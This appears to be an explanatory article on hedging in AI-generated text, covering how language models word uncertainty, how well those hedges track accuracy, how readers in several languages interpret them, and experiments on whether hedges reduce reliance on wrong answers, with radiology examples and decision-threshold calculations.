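# How people and software respond to hedges in AI-generated text

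## What a hedge is, and what it means to act on one

When a chest X-ray shows a shadow that could be an infection or a patch of partly collapsed lung, the radiologist often writes "possible pneumonia". The word "possible" is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a particular claim. Language models, the AI systems that produce and rewrite text, also use hedges such as "may", "probably" and "I'm not sure, but", and they summarise reports in which people have hedged. The effect of a hedge depends on who or what reads it next, such as a doctor, a programmer or another piece of software.

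Doubt of this sort is common in medicine. In *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients* (Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2013), physicians working in pairs sorted 2,466 X-ray reports from intensive care. They judged 51.8% negative for pneumonia, 6.5% positive and 41.7% "possible". The "possible" reports included sentences such as "Bibasilar pneumonia is not excluded" (bibasilar means at the base of both lungs).

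Doctors seem to act differently on such reports. Florin, Ramilo and colleagues followed 568 feverish infants who had chest X-rays (*Radiographic pneumonia in young febrile infants presenting to the emergency department*, 2023). Hospitals admitted 69.1% of those whose reports showed no pneumonia, 85.3% of the 34 with possible pneumonia and 94.7% of the 19 with definite pneumonia. Infants with possible pneumonia also had trouble breathing more often than those with no pneumonia (32.4% against 15.0%), so the wording of the report cannot explain all of the difference in admissions.

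If a program shortens the radiologist's report for the next shift, "possible pneumonia" may become "pneumonia", and a doctor who would have asked for another image may start treatment instead. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) uses the same example of a dropped hedge. In its tests, models turned roughly two in five of the claims they kept into definite ones.

The reader of the summary could also be an agent that orders tests. An agent is a language model that takes actions in several steps, using tools or other models. The summariser and the agent then form a pipeline, a chain of components in which each works on the output of the one before. A handoff is the point where one component passes its output to another that will act on it, and its format can determine whether doubt is passed on. Liu and colleagues built a program that sorts reports into the same three categories as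 the physicians, so it keeps "possible" as a label. If the next component accepts only yes or no, someone has to assign the doubtful reports to one or the other. Among those 2,466 reports, there are 1,189 pneumonia cases if the doubtful ones are counted as pneumonia and 160 if they are not.

### What counts as a hedge

Du and colleagues split these expressions into a cue, the words that show how committed the writer is, and a target, the claim those words modify. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the target is the embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) and the cue is "cannot be excluded". Their scale has five levels: certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), indeterminate ("unclear"), and a level for conditions the writer lists only as something to test for ("rule out"). "No evidence of pneumonia" has a cue and a target but is not a hedge,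 because the writer commits firmly to pneumonia being absent.

A hedge qualifies a specific claim, whereas a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes; consult a doctor" covers a whole answer or product without indicating which sentence needs checking. A refusal declines to answer, so it leaves no claim to qualify. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, code uncertainty cues, disclaimers and refusals as separate features of chatbot replies, and a single reply can contain more than one.

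Software can compare a numerical confidence score with a threshold, which it cannot do with "probably". *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reviews a piece of code and returns the pair (1, 0.99), meaning the code is correct, with 99% confidence. But the paper's method assumes a known record of how often the AI returns each possible pair when the code is correct and when it is not. Without such a record, 0.99 is no better a guide to accuracy than "almost certainly".

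Politeness is harder to tell apart from doubt, because it uses the same words. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, passes on the advice that radiologists should soften most recommendations with "suggest" or "may consider", to leave the referring doctor some room. "You may consider a CT scan" can come from a radiologist who has no doubt about the finding. But referring doctors are more likely to follow recommendations worded in absolute terms than conditional ones.

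Radiologists also use "hedging" as a criticism. McCoubrie contrasts it with the honest expression of uncertainty and quotes an older definition, "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists motives for hedging, including real diagnostic uncertainty, fear of legal trouble, and a wish to soften the impact of a finding. In the broader sense of the word, a hedge can be honest or evasive, and a reader can't tell which from the word "possible" alone.

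### Certainty in the model, on the page and in the reader

Expressed certainty is how certain a text makes a claim sound. Internal confidence is the model's confidence in the claim, measured by something other than its wording, such as the probabilities it assigns to words or the agreement among repeated answers. Perceived certainty is how likely a reader thinks the claim is after reading it. All three are separate from whether the claim is correct.

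All four differ in this invented case. A model examines an X-ray and writes "likely pneumonia". The hospital's glossary defines "likely" as about 75%. When the hospital runs the model 20 times on the same image, only 11 answers (55%) name pneumonia. The doctor, who has seen several cases of pneumonia that week, reads the sentence and puts the chance at 90%. The patient has heart failure and no pneumonia. Changing the text to "about an even chance" would bring it close to the model's internal confidence, but the doctor might still take it to mean a higher chance, and the patient would still not have pneumonia.

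One wrong answer does not show that 75% was the wrong figure for "likely". Checking the figure takes many cases, and about 75 of every 100 claims marked "likely" should turn out to be true. This match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out true is called calibration. Agreement about what a phrase means does not establish calibration, because writers and readers could agree perfectly about a phrase that the writers attach to the wrong cases. *Communication in radiology* reports on agreement about meaning. Radiologists gave "suggestive of" a mean certainty rating of 7.8 and referring physicians gave it 7.59, although people varied widely in how they ranked such terms.

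### Reliance and how experiments measure it

Reliance means acting on an AI's output, while trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right.

Most of these experiments work in two stages. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), for instance, a participant answers a question alone, sees a language model's advice, and answers again. The first answer matters because a person who agrees with the AI may simply have reached the same conclusion independently. Researchers therefore concentrate on the cases where the two disagree and one of them is right, and compute two shares, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas. In plain words:

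$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, then adopted correct advice}}{\text{all cases wrong at first with correct advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, then resisted wrong advice}}{\text{all cases right at first with wrong advice}}$$

A cruder measure, the switch fraction, is the share of all disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It doesn't separate switches to correct answers from switches to wrong ones, so two groups can have the same switch fraction but different accuracy. For example, suppose there are 60 disagreements over yes-or-no questions, with the AI right in 40 and wrong in 20. One group adopts 28 of the 40 correct answers and resists 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so its two shares are 70% and 60%. Another adopts 20 of the correct answers and resists 4 of the wrong ones, so its shares are 50% and 20%. Both groups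 switch in 36 of the 60 cases, but the first ends up right in 40 cases and the second in 24.

This is why a study of hedges needs both shares. A hedge that makes people warier of all advice will lead them to reject more wrong advice but also to accept less correct advice, and someone who looks only at the first share will call it a success. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a graded alternative called the weight of advice. A person who changes an estimate from 40 to 55 after advice of 60 has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.75.

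These measures suit tasks with a fixed right answer, but Raees and Papangelis note that AI-generated text often lacks one. The measures also record only people's final decisions, though the sensible response to "possible pneumonia" is often to investigate before accepting or rejecting it.

### How much a hedge should matter

Whether finding out is worthwhile depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *c* the cost of checking it and *L* the loss from an error that nobody catches. Acting at once costs *pL* on average. Checking costs *c*, if for the moment the check catches every error and putting the error right costs nothing extra. So checking pays when

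$$pL > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

With a check of 5 minutes and a loss of 60 minutes, the threshold is 5/60, or about 8.3%.

An answer can therefore be very likely right and still be worth checking. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and hedges 100 of them, and that 30 of the hedged answers and 27 of the other 900 are wrong. A reader who acts on every answer without checking loses 60 minutes to each of the 57 errors, or 3,420 minutes. Checking every answer takes 5 minutes each, or 5,000 minutes. A reader who checks only the hedged answers spends 500 minutes checking and loses 1,620 to the remaining errors, for a total of 2,120. The hedges save that reader 1,300 minutes compared with checking nothing, even though 70 of the 100 hedged answers were right.

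In practice, the simple rule needs adjusting for imperfect checks and for pipelines. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models verification as easy while it catches obvious errors and increasingly demanding once it requires independent recomputation or an expert. If a five-minute check catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 16.7%. In a pipeline, checking the input to a component does nothing about mistakes the component makes by itself. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) includes those mistakes in its formula. By that formula, if the component fails by itself one time in five, the threshold for a perfect check of its input is 10.4%.

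Doing nothing may also be an option. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds the choice to abstain at a fixed loss, and proves that a check has no value when none of its results could change the decision. Suppose an error loses 600 minutes, leaving the task undone loses 10, and an answer that passes the check still has a 5% chance of being wrong. Acting after a pass would lose 30 minutes on average, so it is better to abstain without checking and save the time the check would take.

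In medicine, *L* can be much larger than *c*. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* reports on patients who left hospital with a pneumonia diagnosis they had not received at the start. Of these patients, 22% got antibiotics late, and 14.4% died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% of those whose diagnosis was the same throughout. The patients whose diagnosis changed were also sicker, with more admissions to intensive care, so delay cannot explain the whole gap. But even if a missed pneumonia is only as bad as losing 5,000 minutes, the threshold for a five-minute check falls to 0.1%, and many claims without a hedge would be worth checking.

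### Used well, ignored, overweighted or stripped

The threshold can be used to judge how a hedge was handled. In the example of the 1,000 answers, a reader who sees no hedges faces an error rate of 5.7%, which is below the 8.3% threshold, and should act. A hedged answer has an error rate of 30%, so the reader should check it. A hedge is used well if it causes the reader to check instead of act. It is ignored if it reaches the reader but doesn't change what they do. It is overweighted if the reader reacts more strongly than the information warrants, for example by throwing away a hedged answer that a five-minute check would probably have confirmed. It is stripped if something removes it before the reader sees the text.

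Ignoring a hedge is sometimes correct. If hedged answers were wrong only 7% of the time, a reader would still be right to act on them, and stopping to check would give the hedge too much weight. When the stakes are high enough that the reader checks everything anyway, a hedge should not change the decision to check, though it may help the reader choose what to check first.

Ignoring a hedge and never seeing it can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose one doctor reads "possible pneumonia", ignores "possible" and prescribes antibiotics without another test. A second doctor would have ordered the test, but software had summarised the report as "pneumonia", so she prescribes antibiotics too. The patients' records show the same tests and treatment. The first case calls for a clearer statement of doubt or a better prompt to act on it, while the second calls for repairs to the summariser. To tell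 the cases apart, an investigator needs the exact text each doctor saw. Proving that a doctor ignored the hedge also requires comparing similar doctors who read the same report with and without it.

Someone can make good use of a hedge and still appear to have ignored it. Biswas and Lin classified users' next messages in 368,644 chatbot exchanges as accepting, checking or challenging the answer, where accepting means going on without a visible check or objection. Their records do not include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. A user who looked the claim up in a textbook, found it correct and carried on would count as accepting, just like a user who never noticed the hedge. This problem is easier to handle with agents, because an operator can store every message passed at a handoff and run the agent again without the hedge.

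## What a model's hedge says about its accuracy, and what readers take it to say

In the example of the 1,000 answers, the hedges saved time because the hedged answers were wrong far more often than the rest. A real model may hedge its correct answers as often as its wrong ones. Even when it hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong, a reader may take "likely" to mean 90% when the model's "likely" answers are right 60% of the time. Researchers therefore measure how often answers with a given hedge are correct, and separately ask people what probability they think the hedge conveys.

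### How to find out what a model means by "likely"

Researchers call any phrase that shows how sure a writer is an "epistemic marker", including "definitely" as well as hedges such as "possibly". In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a set of questions, collected every answer that contained a given marker, such as "fairly certain", and calculated the share that were correct. If 80 out of 100 were correct, then "fairly certain" indicated 80% accuracy for that model on those questions. This figure need not match what people mean by the phrase. If a model consistently wrote "perhaps" before its most accurate answers, a reader who knew this could still use the word to judge how reliable an answer was.

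Across seven models and seven question sets, the link between a marker and accuracy held only for similar questions. The accuracy of answers with a given marker on one batch of questions predicted the marker's accuracy on new questions from the same set with an average calibration error of about 8 percentage points. On a different set the error rose to about 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points when the models stated a percentage instead. The order of the markers also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 is an identical order and 0 is no relation. Markers for very poor answers were also rare. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had a frequent marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time.

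Comparing a model's hedges with its accuracy doesn't separate two possible faults. The model's internal confidence may not match the facts, or its wording may not match its internal confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied only the second fault, in 13 models and 11 question sets.

Suppose a model writes "It is likely that the film came out in 1994". In Liu and Cohan's method the model answers the same question 20 more times, and a second model judges whether each new answer contradicts the sentence. A contradiction counts as 1, and an answer that doesn't settle the matter counts as a half. If 15 answers agree, 3 contradict and 2 settle nothing, the internal confidence in the sentence is

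$$1 - \frac{3 + 2 \times 0.5}{20} = 0.80.$$

If three other "likely" sentences in the same question set score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, the average for "likely" is 0.70. Liu and Cohan call this average the marker internal confidence and compute it only for markers that appear at least ten times. A high value means the model keeps giving the same answer, which may still be false.

### Whether the meaning carries over to another task

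For Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, Liu and Cohan obtained these values among others:

| Hedge | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | PopQA (facts about lesser-known people and works) | HaluEval (spotting false answers) | MMLU (general knowledge) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
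| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A model's internal confidence was far higher when it used "possibly" on science exam questions than when it used "likely" on hard factual questions. On SimpleQA, its confidence was even slightly higher with "might" than with "likely".

Liu and Cohan measure the drift by dividing the standard deviation of a marker's values across question sets by their mean. The eleven values for "likely" have a mean of 0.818 and a standard deviation of 0.134, which gives a drift of 0.16. The drift for "possibly" is 0.32. Averaged over each model's markers, the drift ranged from 0.11 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.40 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Low drift isn't necessarily good. Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers were steady partly because they all meant nearly the same thing, differing from one another within a single question set by only 0.08 on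 the same scale.

Some of this drift could occur without any change in how a model uses the word. If a model writes "likely" whenever its internal confidence is above 0.5, the average for "likely" will be close to 1 on easy questions and not far above 0.5 on hard ones. Liu and Cohan also found that, for several models, a marker's value rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the question set, which fits this explanation. Either way, the reader has to know the kind of question as well as the word, because "likely" has no fixed value for a model.

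The difference between hedging and not hedging carried over from one question set to another much better than the differences between individual hedges. When Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as one more marker, the rank correlation between question sets was 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. Without the unhedged sentences, it fell to 0.33 and 0.27, and it fell for 11 of the 13 models overall. So across subjects, a reader can rely somewhat on whether the model hedged, and much less on whether it used "possibly" or "probably".

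Even within one question set, an average can mislead about a single sentence. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, then gave answers consistent with that birthplace all 20 times. Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge and kept step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, so their figures describe requested hedges in answers produced with little or no such reasoning.

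A model's hedges could fail to match its accuracy because it misjudges how uncertain it is, or because it chooses the wrong words for a probability it knows. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the second possibility in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and allergic reactions. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven others for how firm the estimate was. For example, an estimate of 75% based on 950 cases should get a firmer phrase than the same estimate based on 50.

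The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same prediction again. But they also applied their own ordering of phrases inconsistently, for instance by using a stronger phrase for a lower probability, and they did much worse on firmness than on probability. Supplying the exact probability and number of cases didn't fix these errors, so a model can choose the wrong wording even when given the right numbers.

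### Whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones

A model that is right 60% of the time and writes "I'm about 60% sure" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help readers decide which answers to check. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one.

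Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well a model's ordinary wording distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. They trained a small program on human ratings to turn a sentence such as "I believe it was 1994" into a confidence rating, then compared these ratings with the correctness of the answers. Without any instruction to hedge, GPT-5 scored 0.50 on SimpleQA, meaning that its wording did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.62, and the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 0.76. With an instruction to hedge when uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 0.82, while GPT-5 reached only 0.53.

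These scores somewhat overstate how informative hedges are, because Tao and colleagues count a refusal such as "I don't know" as an answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore score well by declining the questions it would get wrong, even if the hedges in its other answers don't track its accuracy. They also found that GPT-5's wording became more informative when it reasoned longer before answering, so results from quick answers may understate what a model can do.

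Better wording can only help so much, because a hedge can't convey more information than the confidence estimate behind it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers. A model that hedged exactly according to that method's scores would still hedge many correct answers and leave many errors unhedged. In one scenario from the same paper, a model with well-calibrated confidence scores has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

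The percentages that models state can be less well calibrated than their hedges. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared hedges with stated percentages, repeated answers and the probabilities that models assign to their answer letters. They tested 23 versions of modest-sized models with public weights. Stated percentages had the worst calibration, and the models favoured round values such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Letter probabilities had the best calibration on multiple-choice questions. When a smaller group of models wrote free answers, hedges did slightly better than word probabilities, but both were off by around 50 percentage points on average.

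### What numbers readers attach to the words

Psychologists studied phrases like these long before language models existed. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten published *Consistency in interpretation of probabilistic phrases* in 1985, and in 1993 they and two colleagues examined why people prefer words or numbers for communicating probabilities. According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' summary of research on communicating risk, people with weak numeracy often misread numbers, while words are easier to understand but mean very different things to different people.

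Liu and Cohan reproduce figures from an online survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider that show how much readers differ on what hedges mean. The median reading of "likely" was 70%, and the middle half of respondents put it between 65% and 75%. The middle half ranged from 65% to 85% for "we believe", and from 5% to 22% for "improbable". Only "about even" showed no spread, at 50%. The 10-point range for "likely" is narrower than the variation in Qwen3-32B, whose internal confidence when using the word differed by 39 points from one question set to another. But half of the respondents fall outside these middle ranges, and they judged each phrase without a question attached.

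A single reader may also take a phrase to mean a range of probabilities. Terranova and colleagues showed native speakers of seven languages an AI's answer to a question and asked for the lowest and highest probability of being right that the AI seemed to express. The ranges in English were 23 percentage points wide on average. For about 11% of the phrases, the readers' ranges fell into groups that did not overlap. In English, most of these cases were due to one unusual reader, but readers did split over "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct".

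The true disagreement is probably larger, because both large collections of ratings leave some of it out. Terranova and colleagues excluded people who gave very low numbers to confident phrases or very high numbers to doubtful ones. Tao and colleagues started with 50,000 ratings and kept the 12,762 that were close to the average for their level of confidence. Such filtering removes careless answers, but also answers from people who honestly read a phrase differently. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

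### How well readers judge a model's answers

Terranova and colleagues asked what the AI seemed to think, but a reader can see that a text sounds certain and still doubt it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much people believed a model's answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with the model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The participants couldn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from the probabilities it assigned to its words.

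The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini on trivia. All three models are now old. The researchers chose questions so that the models' internal confidence was spread evenly from low to high, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

The study found a calibration gap. To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues group answers by the confidence that people or models gave them, and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Suppose people rate 40 answers at 90% and 24 of those (60%) are right, and they rate another 60 answers at 60% and 30 of those (50%) are right. The groups are off by 30 and 10 points, and the calibration error is the average weighted by size:

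$$0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 10 = 18 \text{ points}.$$

By this measure, people's estimates were much further off than the models' internal confidence for all three models, and on the exam questions people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions probably adds to the overestimate, because someone used to a chatbot that is nearly always right has no reason to expect one that fails half the time. The size of the error may therefore be different in everyday use.

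The discrimination gap is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because overestimating every answer equally doesn't change the AUROC. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. The participants scored about 0.59 or 0.60 with all three models, only slightly better than guessing. In UC Irvine (2025), his university's announcement of the study, Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

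In a second experiment, the researchers paired each answer with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and with a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence in the answers fell with each step down in stated certainty, but rose with the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and the extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". A long explanation can therefore offset some of the hedge's effect.

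Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose hedges match its internal confidence by keeping only the cases from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Both gaps narrowed in these cases. So readers could use a hedge when it matched the model's confidence, and much of the discrimination gap must come from the models' ordinary wording.

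Better judgements did not lead to better answers, however. Participants also had to answer the exam questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Their accuracy stayed the same with honest hedges. This makes sense for people who have no expertise and nothing to consult, because knowing that answer A is doubtful doesn't help them work out which of the other three is correct. The hedge would have been more useful if they had been able to check.

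### The same hedge in another language

Speakers of some languages routinely hedge more than speakers of others, and models reproduce the pattern. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave models the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages and asked for a confidence marker with each answer. People then sorted GPT-4o's markers into weak, moderate and strong. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were weak. Strong markers made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

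To see how readers respond, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person did the task in that language and in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", then chose between using the reply and looking the answer up later. They never saw the answer, so its plausibility couldn't sway them. Because the same people worked in both languages, a difference between the languages can't come from one group being more trusting than another.

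French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. In Japanese, the same people relied more on the AI than they did in English at every level of certainty, including when it hedged. So a weak marker such as "da to omou" ("I think it's") is less likely to stop them from relying on the AI than a similar English phrase. Judged only by its number of hedges, a model that hedges more in Japanese looks safer than it is.

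For strong markers, Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of readers who relied on the AI by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. With GPT-4o this came to

$$0.663 \times 0.113 = 7.5\% \text{ in English}, \qquad 0.789 \times 0.149 = 11.7\% \text{ in Japanese}.$$

Multiplying error rates on exam questions by reliance rates on geography questions gives a rough estimate of how often a reader would accept a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimate assumes that readers accept wrong answers as often as right ones. It also leaves out hedged answers, so it can't show whether the larger number of hedges in Japanese makes up for the difference.

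In the study by Terranova and colleagues, readers judged how sure the AI sounded, while the bilingual readers were deciding whether to use its answer. Japanese readers gave confident phrases lower probabilities than readers of the other six languages did, and readers of Italian and Hindi gave higher probabilities than most others to phrases that expressed little confidence. These results seem to conflict with the bilingual readers' choices, but a Japanese reader could think a phrase sounds less than certain and still consider it good enough to act on.

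The language differences in Terranova and colleagues' study are also less reliable than those in the bilingual study. Each language had only seven to ten readers, so one or two unusual people could shift its average. GPT-5 mini also wrote the phrases separately in each language, so an Italian phrase may have received a higher number because Italians read doubt differently or because the phrase was stronger than its English counterpart.

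### Misuse, or sensible discounting?

If people rely on an answer in spite of a hedge, it is natural to conclude that they have misused the hedge. They may instead have learned that hedges tell them little, in which case it makes sense to give them little weight. How much weight a hedge deserves follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{hedge})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{hedge})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right})}.$$

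The last fraction compares how often the model hedges its wrong answers with how often it hedges its right ones. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the model hedged 30 of its 57 wrong answers (53%) and 70 of its 943 right ones (7.4%). The fraction is about 7, which raises the chance of error from 5.7% for any answer to 30% for a hedged one. A second model might be just as accurate but hedge 10% of both its wrong and its right answers. The fraction would then be 1, and a hedged answer would be wrong 5.7% of the time, like any other. With the costs in that example, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 8.3%, so a reader should act on the second model's hedged answers without checking them. The same behaviour would be a mistake with the first model, because 30% of its hedged answers are wrong.

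How much a model's hedges reveal about its accuracy varies across models and prompts. GPT-5's default wording on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.50, so it gave readers no reason to treat the less confident answers differently. Readers who ignored Claude Sonnet 4's wording after it was instructed to hedge would have missed a lot of useful information.

There is also evidence that people don't discount hedges nearly enough. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, every question appeared about equally often in each of the nine styles, so "I am not sure" had no connection with whether the answer was right. People lowered their estimates anyway. This is understandable, because the procedure as described gave them no feedback, and "I'm not sure" usually does mean something when a person says it. But it shows that readers apply a meaning they learned elsewhere before they know anything about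 how a particular model uses the phrase.

The Japanese results fit this explanation better than they fit discounting based on a model's record. Participants in the study by Rathi and colleagues saw only the opening words of each reply, so they couldn't learn how often hedged answers were wrong. If they discounted the hedges, it must have been because Japanese speakers hedge so often in general. They also relied more on strong markers in Japanese, which discounting hedges can't explain. Some of the difference may come from participants being more willing to rely on the AI in Japanese, whatever words it uses.

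An experiment could separate misuse from discounting by keeping the phrases the same and varying how well they predict errors. Participants would use two equally accurate AI assistants, one that hedges like the first model above and one that hedges like the second, and would learn after each question whether the answer was right. People who discount sensibly would come to estimate the chance of error in a hedged answer at about 30% for the first assistant and 6% for the second, and would check only the first assistant's hedged answers. People who misuse hedges would keep treating them the same way for both assistants. The researchers would need to record participants' estimates as well as whether they use, check or reject each answer, because someone may read a hedge correctly and still decide that checking takes too much effort. Running the experiment with bilingual participants in English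 and Japanese would show whether feedback removes the difference between the languages.

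## Whether hedges reduce reliance on wrong answers

A reader who sees "I'm not sure" may trust an answer less and still go along with it. To test whether hedges change what people do, experimenters show one group an AI's answers with hedges and another group the same answers without them, then count how often each group ends up agreeing with the AI.

### Medical questions with and without hedges

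Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test with lay readers, in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer from memory. Three of the four groups saw answers attributed to a fictional search assistant, "AI system A". The researchers collected the text of these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and picked the questions so that the assistant was right on four and wrong on four. Participants could also consult any other source.

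One group saw the AI's answers without hedges, and another worked without the AI. The other two groups saw hedges on half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedged answers were chosen at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

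| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Reported reading the linked sources | 74.7% | 85.5% | 81.7% | – |
| Reported searching the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
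| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

These figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences among participants and questions. Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less, had less confidence in it and got more answers right than those who saw no hedges, and all three differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

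The last two rows show the effects separately for wrong and right AI answers. When the AI was wrong, first-person hedges raised the share of people who reached the correct answer by about 15 percentage points. When it was right, the hedges did not lower that share. But Kim and colleagues added this split after the planned analysis, and the figures for wrong answers come from only four questions. Even with first-person hedges, people did far worse on those four questions than people who had never seen the AI's answers.

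The evidence on whether hedges lead people to check answers is mixed. The three groups that saw AI answers didn't differ significantly in how many people searched the internet or read the sources. Within the first-person group, though, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. People may overstate how much they check. In the raw data, they said they had relied on the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that a link's title was enough if it matched the AI's answer.

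### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal hedges directly and found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy, so the table doesn't clearly show that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't. The only significant difference was in willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

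Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group reverses the order of the two wordings. An impersonal hedge cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The impersonal wording therefore had at least as much effect on the answers it was attached to.

The first-person group did better whether or not the AI had hedged. It got 75.7% right where the AI had hedged and 73.6% right where it hadn't, while people who saw no hedges at all got 63.9% right. Reading "I'm not sure" may have made people more careful with the assistant in general, and their comments offer some support for this. When Kim and colleagues asked why the assistant expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to limits of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, whose members more often blamed conflicting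 information or a hard question. People who doubt the assistant itself have a reason to be careful with its other answers too. The difference could also be luck, because with about 90 people in each group, one group may have contained better researchers.

If the first explanation is right, the hedge worked much like a general warning that people took seriously. That could be useful with an assistant that is wrong half the time, but with a more accurate one it would make people check many correct answers.

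### From less agreement to better decisions

The argument that hedges improve decisions because they lower agreement depends on four claims:

1. People agree less with an answer when it carries a hedge.
2. The fall in agreement is concentrated on answers that are wrong.
3. People who drop a wrong answer replace it with a right one.
4. The errors they avoid outweigh the right answers they throw away and the time they spend checking.

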